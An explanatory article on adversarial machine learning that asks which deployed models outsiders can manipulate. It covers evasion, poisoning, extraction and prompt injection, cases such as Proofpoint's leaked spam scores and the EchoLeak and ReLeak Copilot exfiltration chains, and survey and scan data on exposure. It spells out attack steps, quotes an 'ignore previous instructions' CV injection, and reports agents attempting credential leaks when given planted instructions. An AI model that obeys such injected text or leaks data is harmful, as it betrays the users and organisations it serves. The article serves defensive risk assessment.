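# Which deployed machine-learning models can outsiders manipulate, and how organisations find out

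## What makes a deployed model manipulable from outside?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Companies and public bodies use such models to filter email, score loan applications, check faces against identity documents, rank job candidates and answer customers' questions. Many of these models process material from people outside the organisation, some of whom want a particular result. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how those people can manipulate a model to get it. The field covers predictive models, which output a label or a number, and generative models, which output text, images or other content. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still counted predictive systems as the majority in industrial use, although generative models get most of the attention.

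An organisation that runs dozens of models has to work out which of them an outsider could manipulate. To do that, it needs a model inventory (a record of each model and its owners, inputs, outputs and permissions) and a clear definition of "manipulate".

### A spam filter in training and in use

To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect old emails and label each one as spam or legitimate. These labelled messages are the training data. Software turns each message into a list of numbers called features, which in this case record whether given words occur. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible. Finally, the developers measure the model's accuracy on messages they held back from training.

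Inference is what happens afterwards, when the model handles new mail with its parameters fixed. The input is an incoming message. The output is a probability that the message is spam, which the mail system compares with a threshold. For a toy filter that knows two words, the calculation could be:

$$P(\text{spam}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -2 + 3\,x_{\text{prize}} - 1.5\,x_{\text{meeting}}$$

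Each $x$ is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A message containing "prize" has $z = 1$ and a spam probability of 73%, so a filter with a 50% threshold blocks it. If the sender adds the word "meeting", $z$ falls to −0.5, the probability falls to 38%, and the message gets through without the sender breaking into any system. Real filters have far more features, but the same trick works on them. OWASP's *Threats through use*, a guide from a volunteer-run software security project, lists choosing words carefully to get past a spam detector among its basic examples.

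Outsiders can manipulate a deployed model partly because training and testing both assume that later messages will resemble the training data. In *SoK*, a 2016 survey of the field, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trace most attacks to someone deliberately breaking that assumption, by changing either the training data or the inputs at inference. Accuracy is also an average, so a filter can score very well on its test set and still misclassify rare kinds of message, which a spammer can choose to send.

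### Where outside data gets in

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can supply data to it, change it or learn from it (NIST's glossary defines the term in much the same way). For machine learning, Papernot and colleagues include the whole data pipeline, not just the model. Sensors or databases collect the raw input, software turns it into features, the model produces an output, and some other system or person acts on that output. In a self-driving car, these stages correspond to the camera, the pixels, the label "stop sign" and the brakes. An attacker can interfere with the first stage by putting stickers on a road sign, without touching a computer.

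A trust boundary is a point in the pipeline where data passes from a less trusted party or component to a more trusted one. An email crosses one when it arrives at the company's mail server. Input to a model is attacker-controlled if someone outside the organisation can choose or alter its content, directly or through intermediate systems. The direct route is usually a public front end, meaning a website, app or programming interface that lets outsiders send inputs to the model. Indirect routes are easier to miss. For instance, developers of malware classifiers train on files from threat-intelligence platforms. NIST points out that attackers can submit files to those platforms too, although the labels come from antivirus software rather than the attacker.

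A model is exposed if at least one attacker-controlled input reaches it, in training or in use. Exposure alone does not mean that an attacker can manipulate the model.

### Reach, influence, steering and consequence

People often call a model "vulnerable" without separating four questions: whether an outsider's data can reach the model, whether that data can influence it, whether the outsider can steer the output to a chosen result, and whether that result matters. The answer to one can be yes while the answer to the next is no.

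Suppose a water company uses a model to rank pipes for replacement by age, material and pressure, and each record also includes a count of customer complaints, which anyone with a telephone can raise. If training has left the weight on complaints at zero, outsiders' data reaches the model every day and has no influence on the ranking. (The next round of training may give complaints some weight, so the answer holds for one version of the model only.)

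In research on poisoned training data, attackers can often degrade a model without controlling which mistakes it makes. Papernot and colleagues describe an experiment in which randomly flipping the labels on about 40% of the training examples was enough to degrade a two-class classifier. An attacker who did this to a spam filter would need to control a lot of its training data, and still couldn't choose which messages it lets through. A cleverer attacker needs less data. According to a theoretical result in the same survey, a learner can keep its error rate down to $\epsilon$ only if the attacker can alter no more than a fraction $\beta \le \epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ of the training examples, which is about 9% for 90% accuracy. General damage can also be the attacker's goal. NIST cites an attack whose spam messages contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on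 them would block so much real mail that people would stop using it.

Manipulating a model's output can also be harmless. Classifiers always output some class, so an attacker who keeps trying can find random noise that an image model labels "cat" with high confidence. Papernot and colleagues consider this a minor security problem because no human would put the noise in any of the classes. That seems right when a person looks at the image, but less so when a system acts on the label alone, for example by unlocking a door.

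All four answers are yes for the face-recognition service ID.me. According to NIST, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, by people using masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. We can't tell from this figure how many worked, but US prosecutors later described a New Jersey man who wore various wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

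A model is manipulable if it is exposed and an outsider can steer its output towards a chosen result with bearable effort and expense. The definition does not include the consequences of manipulation, because they depend on what the organisation does with the output and can change while the model stays the same.

### Attacks on classifiers

Evasion means crafting an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Adding "meeting" to the spam message was a crude case. The general version starts from an input $x$ that the model $h$ classifies correctly and looks for the smallest change $r$ that produces a chosen label $l$:

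$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad h(x+r) = l$$

One method in the survey by Papernot and colleagues made a model assign the attacker's chosen label to images from a standard collection of handwritten digits 97% of the time, changing 4% of an image's features on average. Attackers outside the laboratory often use simpler means. NIST summarises a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which sent images it was unsure about to human analysts for review. The researchers found 100 adversarial images among 4,600 of these, and attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring, without any optimisation. The sample would have excluded pages that fooled the detector completely, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how often evasion succeeds.

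Poisoning means altering training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. It can target a handful of inputs or plant a backdoor. To plant one in a spam filter, for example, an attacker adds training messages that contain an odd phrase and are labelled "legitimate". The filter then works normally until a message with that phrase arrives, which it lets through. NIST regards poisoning as difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. But the real cases it lists all involved systems that kept training on newly received material, and anyone who can send input to such a system can try to poison it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations with Twitter users, and the company withdrew it within a day in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to shift its spam classifier, and others submitted altered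 samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that a malware service would misclassify it.

Two further attacks learn from a model's output without changing it. Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by sending it queries and recording the answers. The copy only needs to be similar enough to practise on, and NIST notes that extraction is often a step towards some other attack. Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. Training minimises a model's error on the examples it saw, so in the simplest method the attacker submits the record and guesses that it was a training example if the error is below some threshold. If the model was trained on a study of patients with a rare disease, a correct guess reveals that person's diagnosis. This is a privacy harm, and a model can be vulnerable to it without being manipulable.

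### Why language models are a different case

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Developers who build an application on one write their instructions in plain language, and the application sends the model those instructions, what the user typed and any documents it has fetched as a single stream of text.

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. When a website looks up a customer in a database, for example, the programmer can write the command in advance with a slot for the name, and nothing a visitor types there will run as a command. According to Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, traditional software treats untrusted input as data, whereas an AI system may interpret any text it takes in as an instruction. The same goes for images and audio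 in models that accept them.

Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction although its operator meant it as data. It resembles evasion, but by convention it has its own name when the target is a generative model. In the direct form, the attacker is a user who types the text in. In the indirect form, the text arrives in content, such as an email or web page, that the model reads on someone else's behalf. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter whose system asks a model to score each CV against the job requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. This may well get the candidate an interview, even though they have no account on the recruiter's system and never see the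 model.

NIST and David C disagree somewhat about how new this flaw is. NIST compares it to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C calls the comparison dangerous. Their positions are fairly close, because NIST is describing where the flaw comes from and David C is worried about what engineers will conclude about the remedy. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely by writing the command in advance and leaving a slot for the user's text. A language model has no such slot because it only predicts the next token, so training it to favour the developer's instructions makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. David C thinks a complete fix may never come.

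Steering a language model can also do more harm than evading the spam filter. The filter has only two possible outputs, so an attacker can at most cause the wrong one. A language model can output any text, and an agent (software that runs a model in a loop and lets it use tools, such as sending email or running code) can turn that text into actions. David C suggests assuming the worst case, which is that an attacker who steers the agent can do anything they could do with direct access to its tools.

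Many company chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and inserts them into the model's prompt. This also adds trust boundaries. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* divides such a system into five stages, with a separate trust boundary at each: collecting documents, indexing them, retrieving the best matches, adding them to the prompt and generating the answer.

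### What access each attack needs

NIST classifies attacks partly by what the attacker must be able to control or query. The table below groups these requirements by the part of the system involved.

| Attack | Training data | Inputs | Outputs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Not needed | Must control the input | Needed to search by trial and error | Not needed, but make the search much cheaper |
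| Poisoning | Must control some of it | Needed only to trigger a backdoor | Not needed | Not needed for simple versions |
| Model extraction | Not needed | Must send many queries | Needed | Not needed (they are often the target) |
| Membership inference | Must have the record in question | Must submit that record | Needed; confidence scores help | Not needed |
| Direct prompt injection | Not needed | Must be a user | Useful for refining the attack | Not needed |
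| Indirect prompt injection | Not needed | Must control something the model will read | Not needed | Not needed |

None of the attacks in the table requires access to the model's weights. Attackers who have the weights can also alter the model itself, for example by publishing a doctored version for others to download.

Researchers describe an attacker's knowledge separately from this access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the model returns when queried. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or know which features the model uses. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they go through the interfaces that ordinary users have. White-box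 knowledge is sometimes plausible too. Papernot and colleagues note that companies ship compressed models inside smartphone apps, where a skilled person may be able to recover them.

The success of a black-box attack depends heavily on the query budget, the number of inputs an attacker can submit. It also depends on what the model returns, since a confidence score shows the attacker whether the last change helped, which a bare label often doesn't. NIST reports that recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. OWASP's *Input threats* gives thousands for an attacker who knows nothing about the model and roughly a tenth of that for one who knows everything. Most of the gap is probably because NIST is describing the best recent techniques. Neither figure is a safe limit.

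Some attacks need no queries to the target model. An attacker can build a substitute model, find inputs that evade it, and use them on the real system, because inputs that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task. Researchers used such a substitute to get past Proofpoint's email protection, which NIST lists as a demonstration and not a criminal attack. In indirect prompt injection, an employee or an automated process submits the attacker's text, so limits on the attacker's own queries do not apply. OWASP therefore lists it among the attacks that can happen inside sessions that access controls have allowed.

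## How does a public front end differ from internal use?

Organisations often divide their models into public ones, such as a customer chatbot, and internal ones that only staff can use. This division is based on who can open the model's interface, but many attackers don't need the interface to manipulate the model. For example, a corporate mail filter has no public page, but it processes email from strangers.

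Six properties account for most of the difference in how hard public front ends and internal models are to attack. The table gives typical values for a public front end and for two kinds of internal model, which differ in where their data comes from.

| Property | Public front end | Internal model, internal data only | Internal model that reads outside material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit input | Anyone, or anyone with an account | Staff | Staff directly; outsiders through emails, CVs, invoices or web pages |
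| Identity | Sometimes known, from a login or payment card | Known, from the staff login | Known for the employee, often not for the author of the material |
| Query budget | Large unless the operator limits it | Zero for outsiders | As many items as the organisation will accept |
| Feedback | The output, sometimes with a score | None for outsiders | Usually indirect: a reply, a bounced email, an interview |
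| Speed of feedback | Seconds | Not applicable | Minutes to weeks |
| Human review | Rare at high volume | Common | Varies, and the reviewer may see only the model's summary |

### How the six properties change an attacker's costs

Restricting who can submit input makes evasion and extraction much harder, because in both the attacker sends the model inputs they have chosen. It helps much less against indirect prompt injection, where an employee's own request causes the model to read the attacker's text.

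Requiring users to identify themselves deters attackers who could lose an account or face prosecution. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that requiring a credit card to sign up sets a minimum effort for any attack. But the identity check may itself be a model that outsiders can fool. Raff and colleagues describe a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to validate invoices. Fraudsters stole photographs of other people, used deepfakes to make the faces respond like live ones, and obtained $77 million. The login on an internal system has a different weakness, because it identifies the employee who asks for a summary of an email but not the person who wrote the email.

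The number of queries an attacker can make matters most for extraction, which means copying a model by querying it. Researchers have copied a commercial translation model this way for one pair of languages. Raff and colleagues note that such services support over 100 languages, so copying a whole service would mean repeating the attack more than 5,000 times. They think building a translator from scratch would make more sense.

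A prompt injection, on the other hand, can work on the first try. For an attacker who uses email, the budget is then roughly the number of inboxes they can write to. If each message succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ messages succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, cites a US government test in which agents encountered planted instructions to leak credentials. Agents running GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 attempted the leak in 4% of the relevant runs on average, compared with 37% for agents running DeepSeek's R1-0528. If each email independently had a 4% chance of success, an attacker who wrote to 50 employees would have an 87% chance of at least one success. The real chance is probably lower, because copies of the same email tend to succeed or fail together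 and the test counted attempts that the agent's tools then blocked. Still, a low success rate per message is weak protection for a large organisation.

Feedback has a large effect on extraction, as the toy spam filter with the words "prize" and "meeting" shows. If the filter returns its spam probability $p$, an attacker can recover the sum $z$ behind it with $z = \ln(p/(1-p))$:

- A message with neither word returns 12%, so $z = -2$, which is the constant.
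- A message with only "prize" returns 73%, so $z = 1$ and the weight on "prize" is 3.
- A message with only "meeting" returns 2.9%, so $z = -3.5$ and the weight on "meeting" is −1.5.

An outsider can copy the model completely with three queries, and copying a filter of this type with $d$ words takes $d+1$ queries. If the filter returned only "spam" or "legitimate", the same three messages would reveal little more than that "prize" is suspicious, because countless sets of weights give those answers.

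Outsiders can sometimes get feedback from a model even when the application hides its output. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (2024), nccdavid of the security firm NCC Group describes an application that shows users only one of two verdicts and returns an error when the model outputs anything else. An attacker who can get the model to answer yes-or-no questions about its hidden instructions can recover them letter by letter. Each answer can halve the 26 possible letters, so five answers are enough to identify one letter, and about 1,000 are enough for 200 letters. The attacker would need more in practice, since language models sometimes answer wrongly.

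Slow feedback mainly hinders attacks that use each answer to choose the next input. A search that needs 1,000 queries takes about 17 minutes at one query per second but almost three years at one per day, and the model may well have changed by then. Delay hinders extraction less because the attacker can send a large batch of queries and wait.

When a person reviews the result, an input designed to evade the model may have to fool that person too. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed patch that, when worn on a hat, stops a face-recognition system from identifying the wearer. Anyone watching the camera feed would notice the patch, which could attract more attention than the face would have. Review is less effective against prompt injection if the reviewer sees only the model's output. For example, an assistant's summary that describes a fraudulent email as urgent helps deceive the reader.

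### The argument that internal models are safer

Internal models look better on these properties. Few people can query them, and outsiders normally see none of the output. Raff and colleagues argue that attackers are less likely to try evasion on an internal model that has no contact with customers than on a fraud model whose customers may be hostile. They also cite an evaluation in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a system succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything about it. nccdavid thinks engineers can make a language model harder to attack by placing it deep inside a system and severely restricting its inputs, although this creates new difficulties.

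The argument seems right for a model that forecasts demand for spare parts from a company's own stock records. An outsider would have to break into the company's network to influence the model, and someone who had done that would usually have easier ways to cause damage.

Raff and colleagues' claim is weaker as a general rule because it covers only evasion, and only how likely an attack is, which is one term in a larger cost model. They base the likelihoods in that model on their own judgement rather than counts of attacks. They also excluded cases in which people fooled a model by purely human effort, which is how attackers outside the laboratory often work. Finally, one of their eight case studies concerns a corporate spam filter, which has no customer-facing interface.

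### Proofpoint: feedback through bounced email

Proofpoint sells companies an email filter that receives mail from the internet and passes it to the customer's own mail server. Outsiders had no page where they could submit a message and read the verdict, but researchers found a way to obtain the scores and presented it at a security conference in 2019.

The filter wrote its scoring details into each message's header, the block of technical information that mail programs usually hide. This was useful to customers, who could see in later systems how the filter had scored a message. The trouble came from mail to addresses that didn't exist. As Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains, the customer's server could answer such mail with a bounce message that included the header. An outsider could therefore proceed as follows:

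1. Send a message to a non-existent address at a company that uses the filter.
2. Read the score in the bounce message.
3. Repeat this with different messages to build a collection of texts and their scores.
4. Train a copy of the model on the collection.
5. Use the copy to find out which words earn good scores, and write new emails with them.

AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the researchers used what they learned from their copy to get past the live system. The researchers, from Silent Break Security, did this as a demonstration, and PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* classes it as an exercise.

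The danger this posed is less clear. Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity 3.7 out of 10. It said the copied score was an interim one that it didn't use directly to block spam, and that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. It also said most customers ran an additional, newer engine whose scoring changed in real time and differed for each recipient. Raff and colleagues also consider the risk low, because the researchers did not attack the other parts of the detection system. Proofpoint has an interest in a low rating, but frequent updates would plausibly make a copy outdated.

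On the six properties, though, this internal filter was close to a public one. Anyone with an email account could submit input without identifying themselves and get back a numerical score, which is better feedback than many public services give. An assessor who examined only the filter could easily have missed this feedback, because it came from a different company's mail server. Customers could stop it by rejecting mail for invalid addresses earlier or by removing the score from the header.

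### EchoLeak: an outside email and a staff assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their work data. That can include Outlook email, files in OneDrive and SharePoint, and Teams chats, according to SC Media. Only authenticated users in the organisation can query it, so most companies would call it internal.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found that an outsider could use Copilot to steal this data by sending one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the team's own account. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out the data flow:

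1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like normal business correspondence but contains instructions for the assistant.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something sensitive, and the retrieval software adds the email to the prompt together with internal material.
3. Copilot's answer contains a reference to an image, and the image's web address contains confidential data.
4. The employee's browser or mail program requests the image automatically in order to display the answer.
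5. The request delivers the data to the attacker's server.

The researchers had to get past several defences. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injection, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy allowed images only from approved addresses. They got round the browser policy by sending the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. Human review would not have helped, because the data left as soon as the answer appeared on screen.

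Security researchers call attacks like this "zero-click". *Compositional Threat Analysis*, discussing a similar email attack, explains that the term means the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link, although the application still has to retrieve and process the message. With EchoLeak, the employee also had to ask Copilot a question, as people do in normal work.

EchoLeak was a demonstration against a live product. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. That is much higher than Proofpoint's 3.7, probably because EchoLeak could expose whatever the employee was able to read, whereas a better spam score lets through some unwanted mail.

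The attacker in this scenario can't query the victim's Copilot and learns nothing until the stolen data arrives, but can take out a Copilot subscription and practise on their own account. That should make the attack easier than the argument for internal models implies. Raff and colleagues make the same point about Cylance, an antivirus product whose detector researchers fooled. They note that antivirus companies sell to home users, which gives anyone enough access to develop an attack. Outsiders can't practise this way on a model that an organisation has trained on its own data and never sold. The security of an internal model may therefore depend more on whether outsiders can buy the same product than on how many employees can log in.

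### Attacks and demonstrations in 2026

Researchers continued to find flaws of this kind in Copilot. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes one that could have let an attacker steal data after a single click. *Une vulnérabilité critique de Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a French news report, attributes the discovery to Varonis Threat Labs. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported CoSnitch, another Varonis finding that combined malicious links with lasting changes to the assistant's memory. Microsoft has fixed CoSnitch.

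The closest successor to EchoLeak is ReLeak, a set of three attacks that Simonovich (2026) published in *ReLeak* for Cato AI Labs on 3 December. They again begin with an email that the employee need not open and continue when the employee asks Copilot for something. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data can leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the environment where Copilot runs code, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed the three attacks between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no case in which they had been used for real. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that the same team had found EchoLeak, and quotes the team's view that "too little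 progress has been made".

News coverage doesn't always separate such work from crime. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". An assessor who counted ReLeak as a criminal attack would overestimate how often criminals succeed against staff assistants.

Criminals attack internal models too, however, and the best-documented case of 2026 involves mail filters. Microsoft (2026) tracked a phishing campaign that inserted an invisible character into words such as "funding" to evade filters. A person would read the word normally, but a filter might process it as two unfamiliar fragments. The volume of these messages jumped on 9 February, peaked later that month at 2.37 million a day, and stayed high until the middle of May. Security researchers had publicised this type of character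 as a way to hide instructions for language models, but the messages Microsoft sampled contained no such instructions.

Most of these messages seem to have failed against Microsoft's own product, where over 99% triggered checks that didn't depend on spotting the character. The rate may differ for other filters. The senders used a legitimate marketing platform that routes links through click-tracking addresses, so click data could have given them a rough idea of which messages had reached people. Microsoft doesn't report whether they used it that way.

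There is less evidence of real attacks on staff assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda analysed phishing emails containing a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden text that could make the recipient's assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. The sender and recipient addresses were the same, so the emails resembled internal mail. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case in which an assistant complied. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection against agents, so more attempts seem likely.

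Barracuda's examples also include a CV with hidden instructions, like the one David C describes. CV screeners are hard to evade by trial and error, because a candidate usually gets one application per vacancy, has to use their real name to benefit, and may wait weeks for an answer that doesn't explain the score. But hidden instructions take almost no effort to add, and a candidate can send the same CV to every employer that is hiring.

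### Customers, suppliers, contractors and staff

Many of the people who can influence a model fall between anonymous strangers and trusted colleagues. Of these, customers with accounts are the most like public users. The operator can limit their queries and close their accounts, but they usually get the model's output quickly and can study it. They may also be able to affect one another through the model. In one of nccdavid's examples, a model summarises forum threads, so a comment by one user can alter the summary another user reads. In another, a model that compares financial records has access to several customers' data at once, so a customer might be able to extract records through it that the ordinary interface would not show them.

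Suppliers can submit fewer queries than public users, but organisations trust them more. Staff expect their invoices, and a known sender's email may get less scrutiny. Barracuda describes an invoice email with hidden text instructing an assistant to add a false priority task about changing a supplier's payment details. Anyone who can imitate a supplier or take over its email account could try to exploit this trust. Attackers can also gain trust by sending email through a reputable intermediary. Microsoft notes that the marketing platform used in the "funding" campaign made the senders harder to identify by reputation.

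Contractors may have access to a model's training data. Raff and colleagues consider an attacker who gets hired to label examples and deliberately mislabels some. The attacker has to produce enough bad labels to affect the model without anyone noticing, which is harder if several people label each example, as is common. This is slower and riskier than manipulating a model by email, but it bypasses every control on the inputs the model receives in use.

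Malicious employees can query an internal model, see its answers straight away and perhaps find out how it works. But they are easy to identify and often have simpler ways to get what they want. Raff and colleagues point out that someone who could secretly alter a medical scan to fool a diagnostic model could more easily alter the patient's record. Whether an assistant gives a dishonest employee any new power depends on its permissions. In the EchoLeak scenario, Copilot could read only what its user could already read, so an employee would gain little by manipulating their own assistant. They might gain more by planting a document for a manager's assistant to retrieve.

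Data that only employees can write doesn't expose a model to outsiders, though an assessor has to consider malicious staff separately. But a message from a colleague's address may contain text that the colleague didn't write. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an experiment called Morris-II, in which email assistants stored incoming messages and retrieved them when drafting new ones. The researchers used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. A malicious email could make an assistant copy the email's instructions into outgoing mail, and in one configuration about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The researchers built the email clients themselves, so this figure isn't an estimate for commercial products. Still, an assistant that reads only internal email may receive outsiders' instructions if colleagues use assistants that read outside mail.

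### What the label "internal" tells an assessor

If a model is labelled internal, an assessor can conclude that outsiders have no account on it. Direct prompt injection by a stranger is then unlikely, as is extraction through the model's normal interface. The label is also some evidence that attackers get poor feedback, but Proofpoint's bounce messages are a reason to check where the outputs and scores go.

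An assessor can't tell from the label "public" or "internal" who writes the material a model reads, whether an attacker can practise on another copy of the same product, or how much harm a manipulated output could do. A manipulated internal assistant can do more harm than a public one, because companies connect internal assistants to confidential files that they wouldn't connect to a public chatbot.

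Microsoft recommends treating every boundary where external data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default, and examining how the system actually operates instead of relying on design documents. Under that approach, the spare-parts model would need little attention while it uses only stock records. If someone later connects it to a mailbox to use suppliers' delivery notices, it becomes exposed, even though the same employees log in to the same page and the model inventory still lists it as internal.

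## How many deployed models can outsiders reach?

In a 2023 survey, about a third of machine-learning practitioners said that outsiders could query their model and see its answers. Internet scans in 2025 and 2026 found several hundred thousand AI-related systems that anyone could connect to. Neither result is a count of exposed models, because the survey covered a few hundred volunteers and left out people who only used tools such as ChatGPT, and the scans detect particular software, much of which contains no model.

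### What practitioners reported in 2023

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) studied how often organisations give outsiders the access that published attacks require. Between April and July 2023, they used personal contacts, social media and online communities of engineers to recruit 271 people who worked with AI. Each participant filled in an anonymous questionnaire about one project, including questions on what third parties could do with its data, model and outputs.

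Third parties could submit queries and see the outputs in 32.8% of cases, and had no access of any kind in 25.1%. Another 25.1% of participants skipped at least one of the relevant questions. Among those who answered them all, about 44% let third parties submit queries and see the outputs, and a third gave them no access.

The researchers describe a further 7.4% of the models as letting outsiders submit queries without seeing the outputs, much like someone emailing a filtered inbox. But they also report that outsiders could query 39.5% of the models and see the outputs of 49.1%, so the 7.4% may instead be models that outsiders couldn't query but whose outputs they could see.

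Grosse and colleagues then used these answers to work out which attacks would be possible. The conditions for black-box evasion held in 34.6% of cases. Those for white-box evasion held in only 4.1%, because few organisations let outsiders see a model's parameters. The researchers didn't attack any of the models, so these percentages measure how often an outsider could attempt evasion, not how often it would succeed.

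Outsiders had less access to training data. Only 6.6% of participants said third parties could access it, while 71.6% said they couldn't. But at least 42% of those who called their training data inaccessible took 1% or more of it from public sources such as the internet, and 10% took over three quarters of it from such sources. An attacker who can publish material where a company collects its data doesn't need access to the company's database. Practitioners may therefore consider a model closed even though attacker-controlled data can reach it during training.

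### Query budgets

Participants also estimated how many queries a third party could make in total while the model was available. The table compares their answers with the number of queries that published attacks need, which the researchers took from two earlier reviews.

| Queries allowed or needed | Share of participants | Black-box evasion papers | Extraction papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
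| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

About 24% of the models allow enough queries for an evasion attack that needs 1,000. For an attack that needs fewer than 100, the share is between 29% and 44%, depending on how many models in the "fewer than 100" row allow enough.

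The first row is less certain than it looks because the lowest option in the questionnaire was "fewer than 10" queries, with no option for zero. Some of the models the researchers count as closed may therefore accept a few queries, which can be enough for a prompt injection.

Only 13% of participants gave a limit of 100 queries or more. The rest of those who answered allowed very few or set no limit. Grosse and colleagues did not ask why, but they found no significant relationship between query limits and company size, team size or the participant's knowledge of security. They suggest that the business model, the application or the industry may matter more.

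That seems likely. A company that runs a free translation website has to let strangers use it, while a company that forecasts its own stock levels has no reason to give them access. The wording of the question may have added to the effect. Operators tend to limit queries per minute or per day, not over a model's lifetime, and a limit of 100 queries a day still allows more than 100,000 in three years. A participant whose system had a daily limit could reasonably have answered "unconstrained".

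### Why the survey probably understates exposure

Grosse and colleagues counted clients as insiders, along with employees. They would therefore count a bank's fraud model as closed to third parties if only the bank's thousands of account holders could reach it, even though account holders are the people most likely to attack it.

The questions about queries may also have missed indirect routes to a model. Someone who builds a CV screener might not think of a CV as a query from a third party, although the applicant chooses every word. The researchers acknowledge that the answers cover only the channels practitioners know about, and that real exposure may be higher.

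Other weaknesses could push the result in either direction. Only 51.7% of participants had models in production, and most of the others were still developing models or evaluating uses for them, so the survey does not cover only deployed models. The questionnaire also asked people with several projects to choose one, "for example your favorite", which may be quite unlike the models that get less attention, such as one that reads invoices.

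The researchers put their margin of error at about 6 percentage points, which matches the standard formula for a random sample of 271:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{271}} \approx 0.06$$

But the sample wasn't random, and the formula doesn't account for who was in it. The participants were volunteers, about three quarters of their employers had headquarters in North America or Europe, and a third of the participants worked at companies with fewer than 50 staff.

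The survey is most useful as a baseline for predictive models in 2023. Over half of the participants used inputs with 10 to 1,000 features, which is typical of scoring models and small classifiers. Among such models, the share that received some attacker-controlled input was probably well above the third that strangers could query and observe. The survey provides no evidence about staff assistants and agents, which many organisations have added since.

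### How scanners recognise model servers

Scans don't depend on what practitioners know or remember. A server on the internet has an IP address and offers each of its services on a numbered port. A scanner tries to connect to ports on a huge number of addresses and records the replies. Companies such as FOFA, Shodan and Censys make the results searchable, so researchers can look for a particular program without running their own scans.

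Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA for 15 programs that people use to run language models on their own machines or to build things around them, using a signature they had compiled for each one. Ollama, for example, a popular program for running downloadable models, normally uses port 11434 and replies to visitors with "Ollama is running". Other signatures relied on a page's title or icon. The researchers tested their searches on known installations and checked some results by hand. By 20 April 2025, they had 320,102 matches.

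They then sent requests without a password to a random sample of the matches for most of the programs:

| Program | Main use | Matches | Sampled services that responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running language models | 155,423 | 80% |
| Open WebUI | Chat interface | 37,242 | 0.5% |
| Jan | Chat interface | 28,445 | 1.3% |
| NextChat | Chat interface | 25,883 | 0.3% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Running Python code | 24,531 | 14% |
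| ComfyUI | Building image-generation workflows | 15,219 | 11% |
| Gradio | Building web demos | 9,729 | 16% |
| vLLM | Running language models | 6,077 | 2.8% |
| FastAPI | Building web services | 4,526 | Not tested |
| Six others | Various | 13,027 | 0.5% to 81%, one not tested |

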